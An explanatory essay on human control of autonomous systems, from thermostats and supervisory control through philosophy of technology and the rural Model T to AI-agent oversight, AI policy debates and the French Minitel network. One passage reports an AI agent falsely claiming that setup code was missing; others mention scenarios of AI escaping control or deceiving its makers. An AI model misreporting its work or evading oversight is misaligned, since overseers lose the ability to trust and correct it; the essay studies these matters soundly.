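# Steering autonomous technical systems, and how it differs from controlling tools

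## What it means to control a tool, a machine and a system that acts for you

An autonomous system is a device or program that chooses some of its own steps towards a goal, without a person commanding each one. Aircraft autopilots, driver-assistance features in cars and AI agents are all autonomous systems. AI agents are AI systems that can act, for example by running code or sending messages. A tool in the strict sense, such as a hammer, does nothing until somebody moves it. People who use an autonomous system set its goals and limits, watch it, correct it and sometimes stop it, but leave much of the rest to the system. "Steering" is a fair word for this work, and an old one in the field. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of communication and control in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan recounts in *Forty-five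 years of man-machine systems* (2020).

People disagree about whether steering still counts as control. It helps to begin with a case where nobody would argue.

### From the hammer to the AI agent

A person hammering a nail has about as much control as anyone ever has over a device. The hammer moves only when the user moves it, and it stops when they let go. Each blow shows its effect immediately, so the user can correct the next one. This control doesn't guarantee a good result, since people still bend nails and hit their thumbs.

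A thermostat makes corrections for its user. The user sets a temperature r, say 20 degrees, and the device measures the room's temperature y. It turns the heating on when the error, e = r − y, rises above a small margin and off when the error has gone. The governor on a steam engine worked on the same principle. Two weights spun with the engine and swung outwards as it sped up, and a linkage then narrowed the steam valve until the speed came back down. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result of each action feeds into the next one. The user of a thermostat chooses r but gives up control over each switching of the heating. This loss matters little, because the device controls one quantity with one action, and anyone who knows r and y can predict what it will do next.

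Sheridan calls the next stage supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the term to a comparison with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the subordinates' part. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and motors and closes the loop itself, so it can act on new information with only a general authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, it only expands commands into detail or condenses data for a display. Sheridan and Hennessy note that supervisors may not know which of the two they are dealing with, because they see and act only through the computer.

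In MIT research on undersea work in the late 1970s, an operator and a program shared control of a manipulator arm. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut once and recorded the position. The program then had the arm grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees and pull. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go and took another turn. Otherwise the nut was free and the routine ended. No one had to specify the number of turns. The operator could still take over by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

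Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, including setting subgoals; instructing the computer; monitoring the automatic operation and making small adjustments; intervening where necessary; and learning from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes adjustments at very short intervals, gives new instructions after a longer delay following an intervention, and applies lessons to the next plan later still. A later list from HFES, the American professional society for human factors, adds diagnosing problems as a sixth function. Even a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" is exercising a little supervisory control.

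Monitoring is the weak point, because these systems are complicated and do much by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy assume that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything, and might be unable to take it all in even with full access. What the supervisor does then depends heavily on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who trusts the system too little spends time checking low-level functions or goes back to doing the job by hand. People can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work by Wood from 1982 in which relative novices handed a task to a computer algorithm although readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

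Engineers still measure how much control a person hands over to a computer on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level one, the person does everything. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then recommends one, and at level five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level six the person has a limited time to veto. From level seven on, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, with less and less obligation to do so, until at level ten it acts alone and ignores the person. If the person is distracted and doesn't answer, the computer does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

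A single scale from one to ten also suggests that each system has one level of automation, when most have several. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore treated four kinds of work separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can acquire information fully automatically and leave the choice of action to a person. They also warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The MIT operator, for example, no longer had to turn the nut but had to watch an arm instead, which takes a different skill and is in some ways duller.

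With an AI agent, the person supplies a goal in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps. The robots that Sheridan described in the 1980s also received goals and constraints, but typically as rules of the form "if the sensors show this pattern, do that". Somebody had written each of those rules and could reread it, whereas nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, and the same goal may lead to different steps tomorrow. A person therefore can't work out beforehand what an agent will do in a given situation, as they could with the thermostat and the arm.

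Researchers have nonetheless applied Sheridan's scheme to agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from his five functions to study how software developers supervise agents that write code. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also applies the functions, treating configuring and prompting the agent as the new form of instruction. But it points out that Sheridan devised the scheme for physical systems with a clear ground truth, and that the more a process runs by itself, the less anyone can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it.

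It is easy to underestimate how hard it can be to check an agent's reports against the facts. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which an agent was working on a software library. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Anyone watching could notice that error because the attempt failed. Later the agent reported that a piece of setup was missing, when the source code it had inspected contained it. A false report like this may produce no warning. A person can check a thermostat with a second thermometer, but to check an agent's account of a program they have to read the program, which is part of the work they had hoped to hand over.

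Scales for agents tend to classify the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant contributes expertise and preferences when the agent asks for them. An approver gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations, and an observer mostly watches. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and traces them back to the 1978 scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The same agent can also move through several levels within hours, as its user changes the settings or stops paying attention.

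### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Philosophers and historians use "autonomous" in another sense, to describe technology as a whole. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, asks whether the next step in the evolution of the technical system is up to us. Those who answer no hold that invention and development follow their own laws, which the people involved merely carry out. Feenberg combines this question with whether technology carries values to distinguish four positions.

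Cars show the difference between an autonomous device and an autonomous technology. The Model T, the cheap car that Ford introduced in 1908, was not an autonomous device, because it went where its driver steered it. Yet according to Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, most historians of the car in the countryside have treated it as an outside force that transformed rural society, which would make it an autonomous technology. The reverse is also possible. A town council might vote to allow a driverless shuttle on one route, below a certain speed, and be able to withdraw permission the next year. The shuttle would be an autonomous device because it chooses its own moves, but it would not be an autonomous technology, because people would still decide whether and how driverless shuttles are used.

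Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. An agent's ability to work unattended for hours does not show whether people could have decided against building it. Engineers have also been drawn to the larger claim, however. Sheridan and Hennessy remark in a technical report that the availability of computers "seems to have set its own imperative" for government and industry to adopt them, whether or not anyone yet knew how to design such systems well.

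### The Model T as a farm engine

Kline, a historian of technology, and Pinch, a sociologist of science, used the case of rural cars to argue against the view of technology as an outside force. It is an example of appropriation, in which users adapt a technology to purposes its designers did not plan.

Farmers began using cars to power other machines before the Model T existed. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, to block up a car's rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, grinder, saw or pump. Others powered hay balers, cider presses, cream separators and washing machines with their cars, and one rancher sheared his sheep with power from a Cadillac. In 1915 a Maine farmer used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery. Men converted nearly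 all of these cars. A photograph from about 1930 shows a Model T that a Kansas farmer has jacked up to drive a washing machine, with his daughter doing the wash.

It is harder to say how common this was. By 1920, 30 percent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 percent of other households. Of 23 New York farm families who gave oral histories, seven remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power. But a 1929 survey of 538 well-to-do Minnesota farms contains no mention of belt power from cars. Perhaps those farms could afford better equipment, since two-thirds of them had stationary petrol engines.

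When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven car makers about the practice in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gear that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. With one wheel spinning in the air and the other stationary on the ground, the differential came under undue strain. The seventh, REO, also disapproved but conceded that farmers could save considerable labour if they harnessed the power properly.

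Ford promoted the Model T as "the universal car", and its magazine ran stories of farmers who used theirs to saw wood and even plough. In 1912 the magazine reprinted a newspaper poem about a car that milked the cows and washed the clothes. Other firms sold kits to turn a car into a stationary engine. These appeared by 1912 and spread in 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce. A company in St. Paul charged $35 for a kit that took power straight from the crankshaft, which avoided straining the differential. Kline and Pinch count 22 companies that made more elaborate kits for turning a car into a tractor, which sold for $97.50 to $350.

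Ford did not extend this tolerance to its own dealers. In 1916 it told them they would lose their dealerships if they converted Ford cars into trucks "and other makeshifts". In 1917, having just launched its own truck, it advised them not to sell truck kits. In 1918 it warned that owners who altered their cars in this way would void the warranty. The tractor manufacturers' trade association asked the War Industries Board, which was rationing iron and steel, to ban the making of tractor attachments for cars. It is unclear whether the board agreed.

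Better machines probably did more than threats to end the practice. Manufacturers began selling small, affordable tractors with belt power, as well as trucks and washing machines with their own engines, and from the 1930s cheap federal loans helped farmers buy equipment. The change still took decades, because farmers had little money between the wars and already owned a car. *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity* (Kline, 2002) describes how many farm families opposed electrification or bought only some of the appliances, so electricity did not quickly replace the old arrangements either. By the early 1950s farmers had stopped grinding grain and ploughing with their cars.

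Kline and Pinch conclude that manufacturers developed tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to what farmers had done. The word "partly" is needed because their argument relies on the timing of the new products, and other causes were at work in the same years, including the near collapse of the market for heavy tractors in 1912 and the wartime demand for food and trucks. Even so, the dealers' kits and Ford's letters are evidence that rural people did more than adjust to the car.

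The car behaved as before. A Model T on blocks turned its rear axle when somebody opened the throttle, just as it did on the road. The farmer chose both the job and how to do it, could see the belt running, and could shut off the engine. The new use brought new hazards. In 1910, a magazine humorist described his car falling off its jack and dragging the washing machine across the yard. But this was the kind of accident that happens with tools, and the family could drive the car again once its wheels were back on the ground. Any changes farmers made to vehicle design came through letters, purchases and companies' product plans, over several decades.

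### Five questions to ask of any system

Unplanned use can work much faster on a network than it did on the car. Feenberg's example is email, which skilled users introduced on the Internet although it had not figured in the designers' plans, and which had become the network's most used function by the time he wrote. A farmer's belt did nothing to the car next door. Each new user of email made the network more useful to everyone else who had it. So a comparison of systems as different as the French Minitel network, an airliner and an AI agent has to cover what users do to a system as well as how they command it:

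1. Who sets the goal? The person at the controls may share this with a manufacturer or an employer, whose aims are already in the design.
2. Who picks the steps, and could anyone have predicted them from the instructions?
3. What can the person see? Watching the thing itself is different from reading a report that the system produces about its own work.
4. How soon can the person stop it, and can they undo what it has done? A stop button may halt an agent within a second, but it does not call back a message that the agent has already sent.
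5. Does unplanned use change the system itself, or only what people do with it? If the system changes, it matters how quickly, and whether the users who caused the change have any say in it.

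## Optimists and pessimists about technology, and the positions between them

Debates about whether people can steer technology often turn into debates about whether technology is neutral, meaning that a device serves any purpose equally well, or carries values of its own. These are separate questions, and Feenberg derives his four positions by combining the answers to both.

| | Technology follows its own course | People can control its course |
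|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism: technical progress sets the pace and society adapts | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool for whatever people want |
| Technology carries values | Substantivism: technology brings its own way of life with it | Critical theory of technology: people can choose between designs, and so between ways of life |

Most people are instrumentalists without having thought about it: they assume technology is neutral. Feenberg's example is the American saying that people, not guns, do the killing. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, he separates this neutrality into four claims: a device favours none of the purposes people might use it for; it works equally well under any political system; it rests on knowledge of causes that holds everywhere; and people can measure its efficiency by the same standard in every country. Someone who accepts all four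 may still refuse a technology on moral or religious grounds, but has to regard the refusal as giving up efficiency for something else. Instrumentalists rarely consider that engineers might have designed the technology differently.

Substantivists think that adopting a technology is more like joining a religion than like spending money, because it commits people to a particular way of life, whereas money can serve almost any. Feenberg's example is fast food. To an instrumentalist, a quick, nourishing meal serves the same purpose as a family dinner with less trouble. A substantivist replies that this view reduces eating to taking in calories, and that a family can lose its one daily gathering without deciding to. Feenberg doesn't claim that fast food caused families to drift apart, and he offers no figures, so the example illustrates the position but is weak evidence for it.

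Feenberg's own position is the critical theory of technology. On guns, he answers that life in a country where they are easy to buy differs from life in one where they are not. A legislature, unlike a single gun owner, can choose between the two.

### Optimists who did not believe in steering

Determinists have usually been optimists, though a reader might expect to find the optimists on the right of the table and the pessimists on the left. Marx thought that technology served basic human needs, and so did the post-war modernization theorists, who expected poorer countries to follow the path of the industrial ones. As Feenberg describes the view, inventors draw on universal knowledge of nature, and worthwhile inventions meet needs or extend abilities that everyone shares. On this view, progress therefore leads to good results without anyone steering it.

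Feenberg's historical test case is Japan. The Meiji government, which came to power in 1868, began with an instrumentalist's confidence that it could import Western machinery to strengthen the country and keep Japanese values. Before long the machinery seemed to be undermining those values, as a determinist would have predicted. Feenberg leaves the case open because people still dispute how distinctive Japanese society has remained.

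Two people can agree that nobody is steering technology but disagree about whether to worry. They can also disagree about whether it can be controlled and still want much the same policy. Feenberg observes that instrumentalists and substantivists both present technology as something to take or leave. Instrumentalists see nothing in the design to argue about, and substantivists think no design would help. Reformers on either side end up limiting how far technologies such as cars or reproductive medicine may go, when they might have asked for a different design.

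### Efficiency that leaves nothing to choose

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case that nobody can steer technology. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954) is about "technique", his term for any standardised procedure for getting a result in the one best way. The term covers propaganda, vocational guidance and sport as well as machinery.

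Ellul's argument starts from how people choose between methods. They compare results and find that one method is more efficient. Picking another then looks irrational, so they adopt it. Ellul concludes that this isn't choice at all, since a machine could do the same. Winner (1977) quotes the passage in *Autonomous Technology*, a book about the fear that technology has escaped human control. Meanwhile, in Ellul's account, people stop discussing what the methods are for. They still talk about happiness or liberty, but take the meaning of these words as settled and put their effort into means.

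Ellul then considers how people might regain control, and rejects the remedies because they are themselves techniques. One is to build machines that regulate other machines. He quotes a description of an automatic pilot, which uses each deviation from its course to correct the course, and replies that such devices are only techniques of the second degree. Another is to study human needs scientifically and make technology serve them, but such a study would recognise only measurable needs. He also dismisses an appeal to humane values as a pious hope.

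The weak step in Ellul's argument is the one about efficiency, because someone has to decide what to count before saying which method is most efficient. A bus uses less fuel per passenger than a car but may take longer from door to door. Even in the passage Winner quotes, a method that was excellent from one point of view loses from another. Ellul doesn't explain who picks the point of view. Winner's discussion suggests a partial answer, that people tend to pick whatever the available instruments can measure. That would narrow the choice without removing it.

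Reason's *The Technological Society*, a hostile review, objects that Ellul turns technique into a person, his "own personal demon". Some of Ellul's sentences do read that way. However, Winner points out that Ellul describes people wanting and deciding at every stage, and that Ellul accepts that technique advances only by meeting social needs. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* considers it superficial to call him a doomsayer. A more modest claim, stated in *Ellul and Technique*, holds up best: using a single technique well doesn't much matter, because each one works as part of a whole. For example, a careful driver still needs roads, petrol stations and a suburb laid out for cars.

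Ellul was less reliable on where all this would lead. He took seriously forecasts by American and Soviet scientists, published in *L'Express* in 1960, that by 2000 machines would pass knowledge directly into people's nervous systems and governments would forbid natural reproduction. Neither forecast came true. The scientists wanted these things and believed they were technically possible, but that didn't mean anyone would carry them out.

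### The drive to control

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the German philosopher Heidegger treats the wish for better control over technology, the usual response to a fear of losing control, as part of the problem. He gave this lecture in Munich in November 1953, after trying out an earlier version on businessmen in Bremen, according to Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology*.

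Heidegger accepts that technology, even a jet aircraft, is a means to human ends, but he thinks this description leaves out how modern technology changes the way things appear to people. An old windmill turned when the wind blew and stored no energy, whereas a mining company sees a stretch of land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal so that its heat is available on demand. For centuries a wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant in the current makes the river a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger calls things that people see this way "standing-reserve", meaning that they count only as stock kept ready for use.

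In Heidegger's account, the people giving the orders also come to be seen as stock. A forester walks the same path as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now directs his work, whether he knows it or not, to meet the demand for paper. Heidegger finds the same attitude in the phrase "human resources". People become more anxious to master technology as it seems to escape their control, and mastering it means treating still more of the world as something to command. Feenberg summarizes the argument by saying that we don't control our obsession with controlling the world, even if we may control the world itself.

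Heidegger's worry has little to do with whether people can control a particular machine. His own example is an airliner on a runway, which he describes as completely unautonomous because it counts only as transport ready for take-off. His worry would remain even if a pilot had perfect command of the aircraft. Heidegger also does not quite fit Feenberg's substantivist category. He denies that technology is an unalterable fate, and rejects both pushing on blindly and cursing it as the devil's work. He asks for reflection, and later in the lecture he looks to art for help.

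Heidegger's view is hard to argue against with evidence, because it treats both building a dam and regulating it as the drive to control. Feenberg complains that one has to look down on humanity from a very great height to miss the difference between efficient weapons and efficient medicines. Still, Heidegger identifies something the other pessimists mostly take for granted, which is that a person can steer very competently towards a goal they have never examined.

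### Drift, and goals cut to fit the means

Winner, an American political theorist, borrows from both men but stays closer to specific cases. He thinks "drift" often describes the situation better than determinism. Many people make limited decisions for limited reasons, and those decisions interact to produce a result that nobody chose.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolts, a Sámi people in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district for fishing trips, and reindeer herders soon replaced their skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles. Because they could now round up the herd in a single operation, they stopped staying close to the animals in winter. The tame reindeer became wild again, and after that only organised groups of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase put too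 much strain on pregnant females. Families who couldn't afford to buy and run a snowmobile sold their animals and stopped herding. A highly egalitarian community very quickly split into clear winners and losers.

Each herder knew what he was buying and why, yet no one had chosen the inequality that resulted. The Kansas farmer who ran his washing machine from his car made no difference to his neighbours, but a herder who switched to a snowmobile helped to make the reindeer wild for everybody, including those who would have kept their skis. Pelto concluded that neither technical determinism nor culture alone explained the outcome, because differences in individual skill and temperament also shaped who prospered.

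Winner thinks cases of this kind expose a weakness in American democracy, which is supposed to work through interest groups that notice a threat and organise against it. When a technology's effects are unforeseen and arrive fast, the people who will suffer don't yet know that they are a group. By the time they organise, it is too late to change the decision, and they can only ask for compensation. The standard remedy is public education and more research into likely effects. Winner doubts this will be enough, because it deals only with the next new technology and leaves the existing technical order alone.

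The same book introduces "reverse adaptation", his term for adjusting ends to fit the means available. For example, computer-marked examinations can record only answers given by filling in squares, and teachers prepare pupils for what the examination measures. By the mid-1970s an official of the American testing organisation had reported fears that schools would stop requiring writing, even though nobody had decided that writing was unimportant.

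Large organisations do something similar on purpose. Surprises can badly disrupt a firm or agency with expensive plant and thousands of specialists, so its managers plan. Planning works better if they also control suppliers and prices, and better still if they can influence the regulators. In the end they have reasons to influence the goals themselves. Winner's example is NASA after the moon landings. It had achieved what it was set up to do, and its leaders looked for new missions, arguing each time that the country shouldn't break up such a team. Winner says there is somebody at the wheel, but the relation between car and driver is no longer the one people expect from tools.

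Winner's evidence here shows that managers try to shape the goals they serve, but not that they always succeed. Congress stopped funding one of the projects he lists, the American supersonic airliner, in 1971, although aircraft firms and their home cities had lobbied hard for it. He also accepts the economist Jacob Schmookler's finding that market demand has influenced what inventors work on, but doubts that demand is decisive.

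### What the bicycle says about efficiency

If Ellul is right that efficiency determines which technologies succeed, the history of a successful machine should be a series of improvements. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined this idea in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the example of the bicycle. Writers had often described its history as steady progress from awkward early models to the sensible modern one.

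In the 1870s the leading bicycle design was the penny-farthing, which seated the rider above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it, partly for the danger of going over the handlebars. Many women and older men thought it unsafe, and it was nearly impossible to ride in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker conclude that it was in effect two machines, a working one and a non-working one, depending on who was judging it, and they call this interpretive flexibility. Makers tried many ways to address the safety complaint, including tricycles and penny-farthings with the saddle moved back. A low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel was on sale by 1879, but nearly two decades passed before "the bicycle" simply meant this general type.

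The air-filled tyre is the strongest example against Ellul. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to cure vibration, which was a nuisance on low bicycles. Racing cyclists didn't regard vibration as a problem, and thought the fat tyres ridiculous. When riders with air tyres began winning races, the sceptics accepted the tyre, but as a way to go faster rather than as a cure for vibration.

So efficiency mattered, but only after people had decided what they wanted the machine to do efficiently. Once the racers agreed that speed was the test, they changed their minds very quickly, which looks rather like Ellul's account. The study refutes the claim that efficiency alone determines design, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that competition can leave people little choice once they agree on how to measure success.

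Winner replied to this school of research in a 1993 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. His main complaint was that the sociologists explained where designs come from but lost interest in how they affect people afterwards. He also distrusted the method of identifying "relevant social groups" and following their arguments, because it misses groups that had no say or were shut out before the controversy began. The disputes over design might also rest on deeper patterns that none of the participants questioned. And he thought the sociologists' deliberate neutrality left them unable to say whether any outcome was good.

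The point about missing groups is the most damaging because it affects the evidence. A study of everyone who argued about bicycles can't show how many people never got the chance to argue. Kline and Pinch partly answered the complaint about consequences, since their farmers altered cars years after the basic design had settled. But those farmers owned the cars, and someone who has to live with a technology that belongs to somebody else has fewer ways to change it.

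### When it is too early to know and too late to change

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, suggested that determinists and their critics might be describing the same systems at different ages. In *Technological Momentum* (1994), he argued that young systems are open to social influence, while mature ones do more to shape society. As a system grows, it acquires power stations and factories, people whose skills are useful nowhere else, and laws written with it in mind. The people and institutions involved then have reasons to keep it going in the same direction.

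An earlier study of his gives a good example of reverse adaptation. The German chemical firm BASF had learned before the First World War to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the war it had the equipment and expert staff, so it looked for other work for them. It moved on to methanol and then, as part of the combine IG Farben, to making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete, and in 1933 the firm accepted price guarantees from the new Nazi government.

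Hughes didn't think that momentum made a system unstoppable. American car makers had strong reasons to keep building large cars, but they shifted towards smaller and cleaner ones in the 1970s under the combined pressure of fuel prices, foreign competition and new laws. Momentum is easier to investigate than autonomy because it is a matter of degree, and researchers can ask what a change of course would cost and who would pay for it.

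David Collingridge presented the same observation as a problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify interfering. Once the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car. Its members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, because dust was the harm they could see.

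Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to prefer options they could correct later, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. This means watching for errors, keeping alternatives available and avoiding designs that are hard to abandon. Leaded petrol shows that correction can be long delayed but is still possible. American garages began selling it in 1923, and despite early warnings from doctors, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped only in 2021. The dilemma therefore describes a tendency, which is strongest where a technology spreads quickly and people build other things that depend on it.

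### The same quarrel over AI

The American investor Marc Andreessen makes the optimistic case in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused, and that markets and invention drive each other's growth in what he calls the techno-capital machine. He argues against steering on economic grounds, saying that prices gather knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. He adds that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that it might have prevented.

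Andreessen sounds like a determinist when he describes the upward spiral and like an instrumentalist when he insists that the machines work for us. But he also calls on his readers to speed things up and names the ideas he thinks stand in the way. He would not need a manifesto if nobody could slow the process down. Prices also leave out harms to people outside the sale, as they did when the Skolt herders all bought their snowmobiles on the market.

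Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject determinism outright in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last of these is slow. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged the factory floor around many small motors and retrained their workers. If AI spreads this way, there will be time to notice mistakes.

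They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world. An organisation can restrict that power even if the capability keeps growing, by limiting what the system may access, recording what it does, and requiring a person's approval for certain actions. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision, so their forecast relies on extending the arrangement Sheridan studied to much of the economy.

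An obvious objection is that competition will lead firms to give AI systems more freedom than is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that carelessness often harms the firm itself. Waymo, which built a strong safety record with its driverless taxis, is still in business, while Cruise closed its service after a serious accident. The example is fair, but it comes from an industry where crashes are visible and a regulator can withdraw permits, and office software has few equivalents. An agent that runs on existing computers also doesn't need a new factory floor, although the organisation around it may need just as much rearranging.

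Later in 2025 the two joined the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes control within a few years, to write down what they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form arrived, and that a system able to do nearly everything people can, if built and deployed soon, would not be normal. The thesis now depends partly on how capable the systems become, whereas the original essay based it mostly on institutions.

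Winner's themes return in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues. They argue that people could lose control even if no AI system deceives its makers or seizes power, as happens in most warnings about AI. They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People express preferences by voting and buying things, and these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so treating them very badly harms the institutions too.

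If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms would replace staff because their competitors do. Wages would shrink as a share of income, so consumers would matter less to what firms produce. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies would have less need of its citizens' consent. The closest existing parallel is a state that lives off oil and can neglect its people. Culture might also come to depend less on people, as AI systems write and select more of what they read. No single person or firm would do better by holding back at any stage, and each change would weaken the means of resisting the others, since money influences law, and law and culture influence who gets the money.

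The argument has the same structure as the snowmobile case but applies to a whole society. It also makes the strong assumption that AI replaces human labour almost completely. If employers still need people for some essential tasks, those people keep some leverage. Another objection is that humans would still own the companies and could instruct their AI systems to look after human interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its owner doesn't align the economy as a whole, and that property rights protect people only as well as the state enforces them. The example of Norway weakens the oil comparison, because the country grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

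Both sides in this dispute see the development of AI as a long series of decisions by people, not as a process that follows its own laws. They disagree about whether control over each system adds up to control over the result.

### What evidence would count

Instrumentalism explains a device's effects well when they differ widely for different users, as the Model T's did, but poorly when the same effects keep appearing whatever the users wanted. One community of reindeer herders isn't enough to establish such a pattern, but the same outcome in a dozen unrelated communities would come close.

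A determinist should be able to show that countries with different aims end up with the same technology, and that those that refuse it eventually give in. France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although its engineers understood the technology just as well. This difference is evidence that countries have a choice. A determinist can answer that Germany will eventually return to nuclear power, but should then say by when, because a prediction without a date can't be proved wrong.

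Substantivists claim that technology shapes values, so showing that societies share a technology isn't enough to support their view. They need evidence that the societies' values become more alike after adopting it, by more than trade or conquest would explain. Japan was meant to be the test case, but the debate continues more than a century later, which is probably evidence against the stronger versions of the claim.

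Feenberg's position depends on cases in which the people affected by a technology changed its design and the change lasted. Two candidates are the messaging that French users brought to Minitel and his own example of email. Failed attempts leave fewer records than successful ones, so a fair test would have to start from a list of attempts, including those that failed. It would also have to include affected people who neither owned nor used the technology.

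Some evidence about AI is already available. When an organisation withdraws an agent's permissions after an accident and keeps them withdrawn while its rivals don't, that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their own work in 2026 also offer some support, but how much depends on why they resumed. Kulveit and colleagues would look at measures that change more slowly, such as the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from them. If both fell for years while voters kept winning decisions that AI companies opposed, the most important step in the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* would have failed.

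## Minitel: how French users turned an information service into a messaging network

Minitel was a small terminal with a screen and keyboard. From the early 1980s, the French telephone administration lent it free to millions of subscribers. It connected them to Télétel, a national network of online services that stayed open until 2012. The administration expected people to look up telephone numbers, train times and news, but many used it to chat with strangers, often about sex. In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg argues that users redirected the whole system. If he is right, Minitel is good evidence for his critical theory of technology.

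The terminal itself was a tool in the strict sense, but the network was harder to steer because the state owned it.

### A telephone directory on a screen

In 1970 about 15 percent of French homes had a telephone, compared with 87 percent in the United States, according to Mercurians' *Videotex, the Internet, and Innovation in France and the United States*. The government spent the next decade adding millions of lines. In 1978 two civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, advised the president to join telephones to computers. French officials at the time feared depending on American firms for both. The telephone administration's suppliers would run short of orders once every home had a telephone, and Feenberg explains that the administration hoped to keep them busy making terminals.

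The main service was to be an electronic directory to replace the printed telephone book. In July 1980 officials proposed installing 30 million terminals by 1992, according to the chronology in Resendem's *Quelques jalons concernant la naissance et le développement de la télématique*, but the government put off the decision. In an April 1981 poll, three-quarters of telephone subscribers had little or no interest in an electronic directory. The administration's confidential study of a trial in Saint-Malo had found that a search took three times as long on the screen as in the book.

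Newspaper publishers feared losing their advertising and campaigned against the project. The Socialist government that took office in 1981 gave them much of what they wanted. The administration could offer only the directory, and anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a computer and run other services. The network was open to private services partly because publishers had fought the state over control of the news, not because anyone foresaw what users would do with it.

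### How a call reached a service

A Minitel had a built-in modem but almost no memory or processing power, so every service ran on a computer elsewhere, called a host. To buy a train ticket, a user dialled 3615 on the telephone, waited for a tone and switched to the terminal. The call connected the terminal to a gateway at the telephone exchange. When the user typed SNCF, the initials of the national railway, the gateway opened a connection to the railway's host across a separate data network called Transpac.

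Transpac used packet switching, which divides data into small packets and sends them over lines shared with other traffic. It set up a "virtual circuit" for each call, so the connection behaved like a private line while it lasted. Users had no part in the state's 1978 decision to back this design over Cyclades, a research network that sent each packet independently. Paloque-Bergès recounts that decision in *Mapping a French Internet Experience*.

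The equipment suited reading better than writing. Hart (1988), in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, gives the modem's speeds as 1,200 bits per second towards the user and 75 in the other direction. At ten bits per character, the terminal could receive about 120 characters a second and send seven or eight. That was still faster than most people type, especially on the Minitel's cramped keys, so the low sending speed did not rule out conversation.

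A billing system called the Kiosque, after the newsstands of Paris, opened to press services in February 1984. It charged users for connection time on their telephone bill. The administration kept roughly a third and paid the rest to the service provider. Users needed no subscription or password. The provider never learned who they were, and the bill did not list the services they had visited. An hour on a 3615 service cost at least 50 francs, according to the tariffs in the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998).

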